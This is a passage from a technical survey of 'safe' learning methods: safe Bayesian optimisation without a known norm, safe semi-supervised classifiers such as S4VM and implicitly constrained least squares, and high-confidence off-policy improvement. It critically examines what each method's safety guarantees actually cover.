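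With one safety function and the settings Tokmak and colleagues used, this takes 71 samples for the first trial and 128 for the twentieth. With 99.9% confidence over the samples, each limit covers the real noise with probability at least 90%. They state their safety theorem for the whole run, but the 90% in the proof applies to the noise in one trial at a time. Extending the 90% to all 20 trials together would need a further argument or a stricter limit.

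In a simulation with heavy-tailed noise, the new algorithm avoided unsafe trials and a standard one did not. However, the standard algorithm used R = 0.00001, far below the actual noise, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would do with a reasonable R. The new algorithm still assumes a known RKHS norm.

### Sampling whole functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) also do without the norm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. They criticise LoSBO for relying on the Lipschitz constant, which they call "likewise typically unknown". In their method, the user instead supplies a procedure for generating random functions that resemble the unknown one. These can include functions with sudden jumps, which no finite Lipschitz constant allows.

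The algorithm generates many such functions, adjusts each to fit the measurements so far, and uses the lowest and highest values at each setting as the ends of the error bar. It certifies a setting as safe if the lower end is above the safety threshold. In one example with 1,000 settings, the basic theory required 21,338 functions. Only 41 of them touched the edge of the error bars, and a method that takes this into account needed 674 functions in its final round and 1,877 across all rounds.

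The theory assumes that the unknown function is drawn at random from the same distribution as the generated functions. With 99.9% confidence over the generated functions, each new trial is safe with probability at least 90% over the possible functions and the noise. If the real machine behaves unlike the functions the recipe tends to produce, the 90% bound does not apply. A user who could not specify a norm must now specify a whole distribution of functions, but can plot samples from it to see whether they look plausible. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong recipe to future work, and their method still needs a finite grid.

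In a test on a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm tuned two controller gains on a grid of 10,201 combinations. A trial was safe if the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its starting position and the pole within 45 degrees of upright. All 20 trials were safe, and the best controller made the pole swing much less than the first one did. The theorem would have allowed an average of two unsafe trials in a run of that length.

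## The safe semi-supervised support vector machine (2011)

In *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, Li and Zhou (2011) proposed the safe semi-supervised support vector machine (S4VM), a method meant to stop unlabelled data from making a classifier worse. Its goal is baseline safety, where the baseline is an ordinary classifier trained only on the labelled examples.

### How a wrong model turns more data into more errors

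"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited a warning by Cozman and Cohen, who explain the harm with an invented example in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006). A classifier has to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. Craving depends on the baby's sex, and weight gain depends only on craving. The best rule therefore ignores weight gain. It predicts a boy if the mother craved chocolate and a girl if she did not, and it is wrong 15% of the time.

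Suppose the designer knows how craving depends on the baby's sex, but wrongly assumes that weight gain depends directly on sex and is otherwise unrelated to craving. Labelled data show low weight gain in 60% of mothers of girls and 25% of mothers of boys. These figures still produce the best rule, but they also imply that about 25% of all mothers have both low weight gain and no craving, when the true share is 31.5%.

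A few labelled examples do little to correct this. With a huge number of unlabelled records, the model improves its fit mainly by matching the 31.5%, which it can do only by exaggerating the link between weight and sex. Its estimates move to 78% for mothers of girls and 7% for mothers of boys. It then predicts a girl whenever a mother craved chocolate but gained little weight, although about four-fifths of these mothers are having boys. The error rate rises to 22%.

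Cozman and Cohen prove that, as the data grow, the model's parameters θ tend to those that maximise

q·E[ log p(x, y|θ) ] + (1 − q)·E[ log p(x|θ) ]

where x is an input, y its label, and q the share of examples that have labels. The first term measures how well the model predicts inputs and labels together, and the second how well it predicts inputs alone. If the model is correct, the same θ maximises both terms, and unlabelled data help by reducing random error. If the model is wrong, the second term can pull θ towards values that describe the inputs well and the labels badly.

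Unlabelled data can still help when the model is wrong. In another example, with two overlapping clouds of points, unlabelled data raised the error from 7.4% to 8.1%, but it improved the classifier when Cozman and Cohen reversed the sign of one correlation. The number of labels also matters. On Adult, a real data set, a simple classifier with 30 labelled examples made very noisy estimates, and unlabelled data improved it, but unlabelled data harmed the same classifier when it had many more labelled examples.

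### A gap in the wrong place

A support vector machine (SVM) does not model how the inputs arise. It draws a boundary between two categories and leaves as wide a margin as it can between the boundary and the nearest labelled examples. The *transductive* SVM, or TSVM, also tries to keep the boundary away from unlabelled points. In the form that *Deep Low-Density Separation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2022) gives, it minimises

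½‖w‖² + C₁ Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + C₂ Σ max(0, 1 − |f(xⱼ)|)

Here f(x) = w·x + b is the classifier's score for x, and the predicted label is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. The first sum penalises labelled examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. An unlabelled point adds 1 to the second sum if it lies exactly on the boundary and nothing if its score is at least 1 or at most −1, so the boundary tends to run through a gap in the data.

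This helps if the *low-density assumption* holds, meaning that a gap separates the categories. But the widest gap may separate something else, like the two hospitals in the earlier X-ray example. Li and Zhou observe that, with few labels and many unlabelled points, there are usually several wide gaps that fit the labels about equally well. The boundaries through them can disagree about many of the unlabelled points, so choosing the wrong boundary can misclassify many of them.

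In their measurements, with ten labelled examples and a kernel that allows curved boundaries, the TSVM raised accuracy on the Digit1 benchmark from 57.2% to 84.2%. With the same settings, it lowered accuracy on USPS, a set of handwritten digits, from 80.0% to 71.6%. A user with ten labels cannot reliably tell which of these cases theirs resembles.

### Choosing labels by their worst case

S4VM first trains an ordinary SVM on the labelled examples and records its predicted labels for the unlabelled points as y₀. It then collects several different low-density boundaries instead of relying on one. Each boundary implies a labelling ŷ of the unlabelled points, and these labellings form the candidate set M.

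The faster of Li and Zhou's two implementations finds the candidates by starting from 100 random labellings. For each one, it fits an SVM to the current labels, adjusts the labels to suit that SVM, and repeats until nothing changes. It then sorts the results into ten clusters and keeps the labelling with the best TSVM-style score from each. The slower implementation searches for three boundaries at once and heavily penalises any two that label almost all the points alike.

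Suppose for a moment that some candidate ŷ is the truth. For any labelling y that S4VM might output, earn(y, ŷ) is then the number of points that y gets right and the ordinary SVM gets wrong, and lose(y, ŷ) is the number that y gets wrong and the SVM gets right. S4VM looks for the labelling

ȳ = argmax over y of min over ŷ in M of [ earn(y, ŷ) − λ·lose(y, ŷ) ]

The weight λ is the number of new correct labels needed to offset one new mistake. Li and Zhou used λ = 3. Taking the minimum makes the method pessimistic, because each labelling is scored against the candidate that gives it the lowest score.

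With u unlabelled points there are 2ᵘ possible labellings, too many to check. S4VM therefore lets each label take any value between −1 and 1, solves this easier problem by linear programming, and rounds the answer. If the rounded labelling has a worst case below zero, S4VM outputs the ordinary SVM's labels.

### Four unlabelled points

Suppose there are four unlabelled points, A, B, C and D, and the ordinary SVM labels them +, +, − and −. One candidate boundary would change only A, and another would change only D. With λ = 3, the options score as follows:

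| Output | If the first candidate is right | If the second candidate is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change A | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Change D | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Change A and D | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Changing B or C would be a mistake according to both candidates. The best worst case is 0, so S4VM keeps the original labels. (With λ = 1, changing both A and D would also score 0 and tie with changing nothing.)

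Now suppose the first candidate would change only A, and the second would change both A and D. Changing A alone scores 1 whichever candidate is right, because leaving D unchanged cannot count as a loss compared with the SVM. Changing both would score 2 if the second candidate is right but −2 if the first is. S4VM therefore changes only A.

The rule does not always require all the candidates to agree. Suppose there are ten candidates and ten points, and each candidate would change every point except a different one. If S4VM changes all ten points, it earns 9 and loses 1 whichever candidate is right, for a score of 9 − 3 = 6. S4VM can therefore change points despite scattered disagreement, but usually not when a single candidate differs on many of them.

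### The theorem and its condition

Li and Zhou prove that if the true labelling is one of the candidates and λ is at least 1, S4VM's labels are at least as accurate as the ordinary SVM's. Keeping the SVM's labels scores 0 against every candidate, so the best labelling has a worst-case score of at least 0. If the true labelling is a candidate, the best labelling also scores at least 0 against it, so earn is at least λ times lose. Since λ is at least 1, earn is at least as large as lose. The argument works for any labelling whose worst-case score is not negative, so it also covers the rounded solution.

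The theorem has no δ, so the result is certain when the condition holds. But it applies only in the *transductive setting*, where performance is measured on the particular unlabelled points the learner received. A hospital could use it for a backlog of unlabelled X-rays, but the guarantee would not cover patients who come in next week.

The S4VM theorem rules out a decrease in accuracy if the low-density assumption holds and the search has found the right boundary. It does not guarantee an increase, because S4VM may return the labels it started with. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) slightly overstates this result by describing S4VM as provably increasing accuracy whenever the low-density assumption holds.

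The condition is very strict, because one candidate has to be right about every unlabelled point. If the SVM had been right about all four points in the example where S4VM changes A, neither candidate would have been correct, and the change would have lowered accuracy from 100% to 75%.

### Twenty-three data sets

Li and Zhou tested the faster implementation on 23 data sets with between 232 and 1,500 examples each, including medical records, digits and text. They used 10 or 100 labelled examples, tried both straight and curved boundaries, and averaged over repeated random choices of which examples had labels. These are the average accuracies across all the data sets:

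| Labels and type of boundary | Ordinary SVM | TSVM | S4VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, straight | 71.3% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 10, curved | 69.7% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 100, straight | 82.4% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| 100, curved | 81.8% | 82.0% | 82.5% |

S4VM's average gain over the ordinary SVM was between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points. The TSVM gained more with ten labels, but it was significantly worse than the ordinary SVM in 12 comparisons with ten labels and 17 with 100. S4VM was never significantly worse, and it was significantly better in 12 and 14. (The published tallies add up to 44 comparisons for each number of labels, although 23 data sets and two types of boundary make 46.)

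"Never significantly worse" is a weaker claim than "never worse". S4VM's average accuracy was below the ordinary SVM's in 19 of the 92 combinations of data set, boundary type and number of labels, though never by more than 1.2 points. Because these are averages over repeated trials, some single trials must have gone worse, and a user normally has only one set of labels and therefore one trial.

Because S4VM is cautious, it also missed some of the largest gains. On Digit1, where the TSVM had gained 27 points, S4VM gained about six. On the artificial data set g241c, the TSVM with a straight boundary and ten labels improved from 54.5% to 78.3%, while S4VM reached only 54.6%.

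Other ways of using the same candidates were less safe. Giving every candidate an equal vote did significantly worse than the ordinary SVM in 15 comparisons with ten labels and 12 with 100. Picking the candidate that scored best on the TSVM's own objective did significantly worse in six comparisons with ten labels and three with 100. This suggests that much of the safety comes from the comparison with the baseline, and not just from the variety of boundaries. The slower implementation, which Li and Zhou ran on 12 data sets, also avoided significant losses, but its average gain was half a point with ten labels and zero with 100.

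### Does it deserve the name "safe"?

Users cannot check whether the truth is among the candidates, because they would need the labels of the unlabelled points, and with those they would not need S4VM. In *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) call the assumptions behind popular semi-supervised methods "essentially untestable" and list S4VM among the methods whose guarantees need strong assumptions or a lot of computation. They would reserve "safe" for methods with theoretical guarantees at least as strong as those for training on the labelled data alone. S4VM seems to fall short of this standard, since an ordinary SVM does not need a gap between the categories.

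The experiments strengthen the objection, because they show that the condition usually failed. If the truth had been among the candidates, the best candidate would have been 100% accurate, but Li and Zhou report that its accuracy averaged about 74% with ten labels and 83% with 100. They also acknowledge that a low-density boundary seldom matches the truth.

They answer that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so S4VM may still work when the condition doesn't hold. They add that S4VM resembles *ensemble methods*, which combine several classifiers and often do better than any single one. This is a fair reply, but it rests the case for safety on the experiments instead of the theorem. The theorem can be extended to candidates that are nearly right. If the closest candidate mislabels k points, S4VM makes at most 2k more errors than the ordinary SVM. When the best candidate mislabels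 26% of the points, this bound allows accuracy to fall by 52 percentage points, so it cannot explain why the measured losses were so small.

The wording of the claim has also changed. In an early preprint, *S4VM*, Li and Zhou (2010) wanted methods that often improve performance and rarely reduce it. In the 2011 paper, the goal was methods that never reduce it, and in the 2015 journal version, methods that do not *significantly* reduce it. "Rarely" fits the evidence best. Li and Zhou made a similarly modest claim for S3VM-us, a related method that uses only the unlabelled points most likely to help. *Improving Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines Through Unlabeled Instances Selection* reports that S3VM-us was much less likely than existing methods to reduce performance.

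Even where the theorem holds, it protects only accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. With λ = 3, S4VM could correct three false alarms but introduce one missed tumour, and still count as an improvement. Li and Liang (2019), in *Safe semi-supervised learning*, treat safety under different performance measures as a separate problem from choosing between uncertain models.

Li and Zhou could not simply have dropped the condition. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) describes a proof that, for a broad class of classifiers, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled points for which the semi-supervised classifier does worse than the supervised one.

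## When unlabelled data can and cannot be guaranteed not to hurt

S4VM's guarantee holds only if one of its candidate labellings is right. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, asked what can be guaranteed without any such condition. They proved that neither the support vector machine nor logistic regression has a semi-supervised version that is safe in a strict sense, but that least squares classification sometimes does. Mey and Loog describe this proof in their survey.

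### A criterion that covers every labelling

Like the SVMs of the previous section, a linear classifier gives each input x a score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. Training chooses the weights that minimise a total loss. In a *margin loss*, the loss on each example depends only on m = y·f(x), where y is the true label. A positive m means that the prediction is right, and a large m means that it is also confident. Common choices are

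- hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use
- logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which logistic regression uses
- squared loss, (1 − m)², which least squares classification uses

Hinge and logistic loss never rise as m increases. Squared loss falls until m = 1 and then rises, so it penalises correct predictions whose scores are too high.

Suppose someone uses the unlabelled points to replace the supervised classifier with a new one. For any labelling q of those points, let D(q) be the new classifier's total loss on all the points, labelled and unlabelled, minus the supervised classifier's. Krijthe and Loog call the new classifier safe if

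D(q) ≤ 0 for every possible labelling q

They also require D(q) to be below zero for at least one labelling, since otherwise there would be no reason to switch.

The criterion is strict because a user has only one data set, and its true labelling could be any of the possible ones. The criterion uses the training loss instead of accuracy to isolate the effect of the unlabelled data. If a semi-supervised version of logistic regression made fewer errors, it might be because it was in effect minimising a different loss, which the user could have done without unlabelled data.

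### Why hinge and logistic loss leave no room

The supervised classifier has the lowest possible loss on the labelled points, and in their proof Krijthe and Loog assume that no other classifier ties with it. Any other classifier therefore has a higher loss on those points, by some amount M > 0. To do at least as well overall, it must have a loss at least M lower than the supervised classifier's on the unlabelled points.

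Raising an unlabelled point's score cannot reduce the loss on that point if its label is −1, and lowering the score cannot reduce the loss if the label is +1. Every unlabelled point therefore has a possible label for which the new classifier does not reduce the loss. If all the points have those labels, D(q) is at least M, and the new classifier is worse.

The argument doesn't depend on how anyone found the new classifier, so a cleverer algorithm cannot get around it. One might reply that the worst labelling could be absurd, and that nobody needs protection from it. Krijthe and Loog's version for *soft* labels, which give each point a probability of being +1, answers this. For logistic regression, the soft labels that defeat every alternative are

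q = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x)))

These are exactly the probabilities that the supervised classifier already assigns. Guaranteeing that a change does no harm would require ruling out that the supervised classifier was right, which unlabelled points cannot do.

Mey and Loog's survey also covers when unlabelled inputs carry information about labels. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) distinguish predicting an effect from its causes and predicting a cause from its effects. In their model, unlabelled records may help a classifier that predicts a disease from its symptoms. If the classifier instead predicts the disease from its causes, learning how common those causes are gives no information about how they lead to the disease. Mey and Loog add that unlabelled data can still be useful even then, because a classifier's expected loss also depends on which inputs it will be given.

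### Why squared loss escapes

Squared loss takes advantage of this. The table shows what happens to the loss on one unlabelled point when its score changes.

| Loss | Change in score | If the label is +1 | If the label is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.2 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Hinge | 3 to 2 | 0 to 0 | 4 to 3 |
| Squared | 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 9 |

With squared loss, lowering an unlabelled point's score from 3 to 2 reduces the loss on that point by at least 3, whichever label is correct. If the new classifier's loss on the labelled points is higher by less than 3, its total loss is therefore lower for every possible labelling. With hinge loss, the same change does not reduce the loss if the label is +1, so it cannot offset even a small increase in loss on the labelled points.

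To find the safest improvement, Krijthe and Loog choose the classifier that minimises the largest D(q). For losses that fall until m = 1 and rise afterwards, they prove that this classifier beats the supervised one if every unlabelled point has a score above 1 or below −1. The theorem also requires the total loss to be strictly convex, so that it has a single lowest point. For squared loss, if there are at least as many unlabelled points as features, it is enough for the average squared score of the unlabelled points to exceed 1.

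A user can check this condition because, unlike S4VM's, it doesn't involve the missing labels. If it fails, the supervised classifier may already be the best choice by this criterion.

### Contrastive pessimistic likelihood

Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, had already applied the same kind of pessimism to classifiers that model the inputs as well as the labels. One of these is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which describes each category as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Each cloud has its own centre, but they all have the same shape. Training chooses the parameters θ that maximise the log-likelihood L, a measure of how well the model predicts the inputs and labels together. Loog's method chooses

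θ_semi = argmax over θ of min over q of [ L(θ; q) − L(θ_sup; q) ]

where θ_sup are the supervised parameters and q is a soft labelling of the unlabelled points. The method is *contrastive* because it measures the gain over the supervised solution, and *pessimistic* because it assumes the labelling that makes this gain smallest.

Keeping the supervised parameters θ_sup gives a gain of exactly zero for every labelling, so the highest achievable worst-case gain is never negative. The semi-supervised parameters θ_semi, which achieve it, therefore have at least as high a log-likelihood as θ_sup on the full training set with the true labels. This holds for any classifier trained by maximum likelihood, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because θ_semi could equal θ_sup.

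For LDA, Loog proves that the semi-supervised solution is almost always strictly better than the supervised one. In LDA, the average of the category centres, weighted by category size, always equals the average of the training inputs. If the labelled inputs average 5 and all the inputs together average 6, the supervised centres average 5, while the centres in Loog's solution must average 6 whatever the labels are. The best solution is unique, so Loog's solution must be strictly better whenever it differs from the supervised one. The log-likelihood improves with probability 1 if the features vary continuously, there is at least one unlabelled point, and the supervised problem is well-posed. When the features are discrete, the two averages may coincide by chance, but the log-likelihood is still strictly higher on average.

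Loog finds the solution by alternating between fitting LDA to the current soft labels and shifting those labels in the direction that reduces the gain fastest. He tested the method on 16 data sets, each with only slightly more than twice as many labelled examples as features, and repeated each test 1,000 times. He reports improvements in both log-likelihood and error rate on separate test data.

The theorem covers only log-likelihood, which partly measures how well the model predicts the inputs. A model that describes the inputs better can predict the labels worse, as happened in Cozman and Cohen's example of babies and chocolate. Loog acknowledges that a higher likelihood does not always mean a lower error rate, so his case also depends on the test results.

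### Least squares with implicit constraints

*Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints*, also by Krijthe and Loog, uses the unlabelled points to narrow down the possible classifiers. Each possible soft labelling of these points gives a least squares classifier trained on all the data, and one of these is the classifier that the true labels would give. Implicitly constrained least squares (ICLS) picks the one from this set with the lowest squared loss on the labelled examples, using quadratic programming without listing the labellings.

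Suppose there is one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, the labels are 0 and 1, and the classifier predicts βx. A learner that knows this distribution can calculate that every possible labelling gives a β between −0.75 and 0.75. A single labelled example with x = 0.5 and label 1 gives a supervised estimate of β = 2, which must be too high. ICLS reduces it to 0.75. The best β is in this interval, so it is closer to 0.75 than to 2. Expected squared loss grows with distance from the best β, so the ICLS estimate has a lower loss than the supervised one.

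The theorem generalises this example. With one feature, no constant term and a known distribution of the feature, ICLS never has a higher expected squared loss on new data than the supervised classifier. Knowing the distribution amounts to having unlimited unlabelled data. Krijthe and Loog have no proof for several features, but suggest that a weaker result, about average performance, may hold in that case.

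The method also would not be useful for logistic regression. The soft labels used to rule out every alternative in the impossibility proof also reproduce the supervised classifier, so that classifier would always be among those permitted. The method would then return it unchanged, because it picks the permitted classifier with the lowest loss on the labelled examples.

In experiments repeated 100 times on each of 16 data sets, the average error rate of ICLS was never higher than the supervised classifier's, to the nearest percentage point. ICLS had a higher error rate in 75 of the 1,600 repetitions, mostly on three medical data sets and one about blood donation. *Self-learning*, in which a classifier repeatedly retrains on its own predictions, did worse than the supervised classifier in 261 repetitions. On four of the data sets, a transductive SVM did worse than an ordinary SVM in at least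 92 of the 100 repetitions.

These results make ICLS look safe, but only relative to a supervised least squares classifier that did badly. On most data sets, that classifier had barely more labelled examples than features, and it had no regularisation to keep its weights small. On Digit1, using unlabelled data through ICLS reduced the error rate from 42% to 20%, but switching to an ordinary SVM trained on the labelled examples alone would have reduced it to 8%.

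### A lower loss with more mistakes

A guarantee about squared loss does not prevent a drop in accuracy. Suppose two unlabelled points both have the true label +1. The supervised classifier gives them scores of 3 and 0.1, and a new classifier gives them 2 and −0.1. The total squared loss on the two points falls from 4.81 to 2.21, but the new classifier misclassifies the second point. For any labelling of the two points, the new classifier's total loss on them is lower by at least 2.6, so it meets the strict criterion if the loss on the labelled points rises by less than that.

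No method could give the same guarantee for accuracy on the unlabelled points, because whenever a new classifier changes some of the predicted labels, the supervised classifier may have been right about every label that changed. A useful guarantee about accuracy therefore needs an assumption about the labels, such as the one S4VM makes.

Krijthe and Loog acknowledge that squared loss may improve where it is a poor guide to accuracy, because it penalises even correct predictions when their scores are high. They reply that ordinary least squares classifiers are often about as accurate as SVMs, so lowering the squared loss often helps. This is a reasonable expectation, but the theorem does not prove it.

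Like S4VM's theorem, the strict criterion and Loog's theorems are transductive, so they do not cover new data. Krijthe and Loog argue that the difference between the transductive setting and new data shrinks as the number of unlabelled points grows, because the points represent the population better. Of the theorems described so far, only the one for ICLS directly covers new data, and it applies only to data with one feature.

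### Removing the bias from deep learning methods

Deep neural networks don't have the convex losses that these proofs need. Schmutz and colleagues therefore give up the comparison with every labelling and ask whether the training objective is right on average. Most deep semi-supervised methods minimise

(1/n_l) Σ L(x, y) over labelled examples + (λ/n_u) Σ H(x) over unlabelled examples

Here L is the ordinary loss, n_l and n_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, and λ is a weight. H is a term that needs no label. In *pseudo-labelling*, for instance, H is the loss the network would have if its own most likely prediction were correct, so H is low when the network is confident.

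What a user wants to minimise is R, the expected loss on new data. The average value of the objective is R + λE[H], so the method prefers confident networks even where confidence is unjustified, and collecting more data does not remove this preference. Schmutz and colleagues subtract the same term, evaluated on the labelled examples:

(1/n_l) Σ L(x, y) over labelled + (λ/n_u) Σ H(x) over unlabelled − (λ/n_l) Σ H(x) over labelled

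If the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, both averages of H have the same expected value. These expected values cancel, leaving R for any fixed network and any λ. The new objective therefore rewards a network's confidence on unlabelled examples only to the extent that it exceeds its confidence on labelled ones.

The assumption is that labels are *missing completely at random*, meaning that whether an example has a label is independent of both its input and its true label. This would be true if a hospital chose X-rays for labelling by lottery, but not if radiologists labelled the clearest images first.

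An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Schmutz and colleagues show that, with the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is

1 − (n_u/n)·ρ²

times the variance when using labelled data alone, where n is the total number of examples and ρ is the correlation between L and H. If nine-tenths of the examples are unlabelled and ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by about 22%. If λ is more than twice the best value, the variance is higher than with labelled data alone. The best value depends on the covariance between L and H, and when Schmutz and colleagues tried to estimate this from a few labels, the results were unsatisfactory. A user therefore cannot be sure of choosing a λ that helps.

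They also prove that, under standard conditions, the method converges to the best available network as the amount of data grows, and they bound its error on new data. Neither result rules out a worse network on a particular data set.

### Tests of the debiased estimator

On DermaMNIST, a set of medical images in which one category dominates, pseudo-labelling did worse than training on the labelled data alone. It assigned the dominant category too often and then learned from those labels. With 1,000 labelled images, accuracy averaged over the categories fell from 26.9% to 22.0%. Debiased pseudo-labelling reached 28.8%, but its margin of error overlapped with that of training on the labelled data alone.

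Schmutz and colleagues also debiased FixMatch, a method from 2020. FixMatch predicts a label from a slightly altered image and, if the prediction is confident, trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. To increase the correlation between L and H, they first modified FixMatch to heavily alter the labelled images too. The table gives accuracies on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and CIFAR-100 with 10,000.

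| Method | CIFAR-10 | Worst category | CIFAR-100 | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 87.3% | 70.1% | 62.6% | 28% |
| Modified FixMatch | 93.9% | 82.3% | 69.3% | 23% |
| Debiased version | 95.4% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 31% |
| Original FixMatch | 95.5% | 86.9% | 71.9% | 29% |

On CIFAR-100, modified FixMatch raised overall accuracy but did worse than the labelled-only network on its worst category, and debiasing reversed this. But these figures come from a single split of the data, and the original FixMatch did about as well overall without debiasing. The main benefit elsewhere was better *calibration*, meaning that the network's predicted probabilities more closely matched how often it was right.

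In experiments like these, researchers usually take a fully labelled data set and hide labels at random, so the assumption about missing labels is true by design. The results do not show what happens when that assumption is false.

### Unlabelled data with unseen categories

Semi-supervised learning can fail when the unlabelled data contain categories absent from the labelled data, as when someone trains a network to distinguish cats from dogs using unlabelled photographs that include foxes. Guo and colleagues (2020) designed DS3L for this case. It solves a *bi-level* problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. According to Schmutz and colleagues, the solution has no higher loss on the labelled training examples than a network trained on those examples alone, whatever the distribution of the data. In practice, DS3L can solve the problem only approximately. Guo and colleagues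 also bound the error on new data.

The guarantee about labelled examples is weaker than it sounds, because a network trained only on those examples already minimises its loss on them and may have little or no room to improve. A large network can also fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. The bound on new data is more relevant, but it only limits the error and does not show that the error is smaller than the supervised network's.

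### What "safe" has meant in this literature

Schmutz and colleagues collected the guarantees from earlier papers on safe semi-supervised learning. Kawakita and Takeuchi (2014) proved that their method's parameters vary less between data sets than the supervised ones do when the data set is large and at least half of it is unlabelled. Li, Kwok and Zhou (2016) proved that their method improves whichever performance measure the user chooses, provided the data have a suitable structure, such as clusters that match the categories. Trapp and colleagues (2017) proved only that the training loss is lower.

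The same list describes Loog's guarantee as applying to the labelled examples, but his lemma covers the labelled and unlabelled points together. The supervised parameters already maximise the likelihood on the labelled examples alone, so no other parameters can have a higher likelihood on them.

The same classifier can be safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under another. A method with lower variance on average can still do worse on a hospital's only data set, which Krijthe and Loog's criterion would forbid. A network that memorises its labelled X-rays could meet the condition on labelled loss and still misdiagnose most new patients. Schmutz and colleagues' own standard, which S4VM seemed not to meet, compares what can be proved about a method and about training on labelled data alone, not the resulting classifiers. It also assumes that the supervised method is a good baseline,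 which is doubtful if labels are not missing at random, because the labelled examples may then misrepresent the population.

A user could instead test the two classifiers on labelled data and adopt the semi-supervised one only if its error rate is significantly lower. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification* discusses this approach, which needs no assumption about gaps or clusters. But people use semi-supervised learning because they have few labels, and with few labels only a very large improvement will pass the test. The user will therefore usually keep the supervised classifier, even when the semi-supervised one is better.

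## Changing a policy only when it is probably no worse (2015–2019)

Someone with a working policy can apply the same kind of test to a new one, and keep the old policy until they can conclude from the data, with high confidence, that the new one is at least as good. Data are often easier to get here than for classifiers, because a website or clinic records the outcome of every decision it makes. But these records all come from the old policy, which makes the new one difficult to test.

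### The test with direct evaluations

Suppose each episode earns a return between 0 and 1. The old policy's true average is 0.60, and a new policy averages 0.64 in a trial of n episodes. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a lower bound on the new policy's true average that is wrong with probability at most δ:

lower bound = 0.64 − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and 500 episodes, the inequality subtracts about 0.055. The lower bound is then 0.585, so the old policy stays. With 2,000 episodes, it subtracts about 0.027 and the lower bound is 0.613, so the new policy replaces the old one. Justifying the change would take at least 937 episodes. If the new policy averaged only 0.62, it would take four times as many.

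After 500 episodes, the new policy is probably better, but the change is refused because the evidence is too weak to limit the risk of a worse policy to 5%.

### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

This test exposes people to the new policy for hundreds of episodes before anyone knows whether it is good enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by estimating its value from episodes that the old policy generated. They use *importance weighting*, which multiplies the return of each recorded episode by

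π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × π_new(a₂|s₂)/π_old(a₂|s₂) × …

with one factor for each step. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often count for more, and the others count for less.

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two adverts. Advert A earns 0.66 on average and B earns 0.58. The old policy shows A to a quarter of visitors, so it earns 0.25 × 0.66 + 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.60. A new policy would show A to three-quarters of visitors. Each recorded visit with A therefore gets a weight of 3, and each visit with B a weight of 1/3. The weighted average is 0.25 × 3 × 0.66 + 0.75 × ⅓ × 0.58 = 0.64, which is what the new policy would earn.

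The estimate is right on average but much noisier than a direct trial, because a few heavily weighted episodes can dominate it. The weighted returns range from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1. This triples the margin subtracted using Hoeffding's inequality, so confirming the same improvement takes about 8,400 visits instead of 937. With ten such choices in each episode, the largest weight is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the same test would take more than three trillion episodes.

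Thomas and colleagues use a better inequality from their paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It replaces every weighted return above some cap c with c. Returns are never negative, and capping can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the true one. One term the inequality subtracts is proportional to c. With 2,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.043 when c is 10 and 0.43 when c is 100. A low cap makes the bound tighter but discards more of the new policy's best results. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data it has for the bound to choose c, and the rest to calculate the bound.

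Thomas and colleagues also tried two less cautious bounds, one from Student's t-test and one from *bootstrapping*, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Both rely on approximations that may fail, so they call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe". On artificial data with occasional very large values, the capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, while the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, which was the intended error rate.

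### Keeping the search separate from the test

A learning algorithm considers many policies, and each bad one has some chance of passing the test by luck. If the algorithm tests thousands of bad policies on the same data, at least one will almost certainly pass.

Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate and the other four-fifths to test it once. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance is below the level the user requires, usually the old policy's performance, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The search is designed to find a candidate likely to pass the test. When data are scarce, it also limits how far the candidate can depart from the old policy.

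In Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method with the capped bound found an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with the limit on departures. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. Thomas and colleagues also tested a small grid world and an advertising problem based on data from a Fortune 20 company. They found no errors in either, though they ran only ten trials of the advertising problem. In Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6%, compared with the 5% they had allowed.

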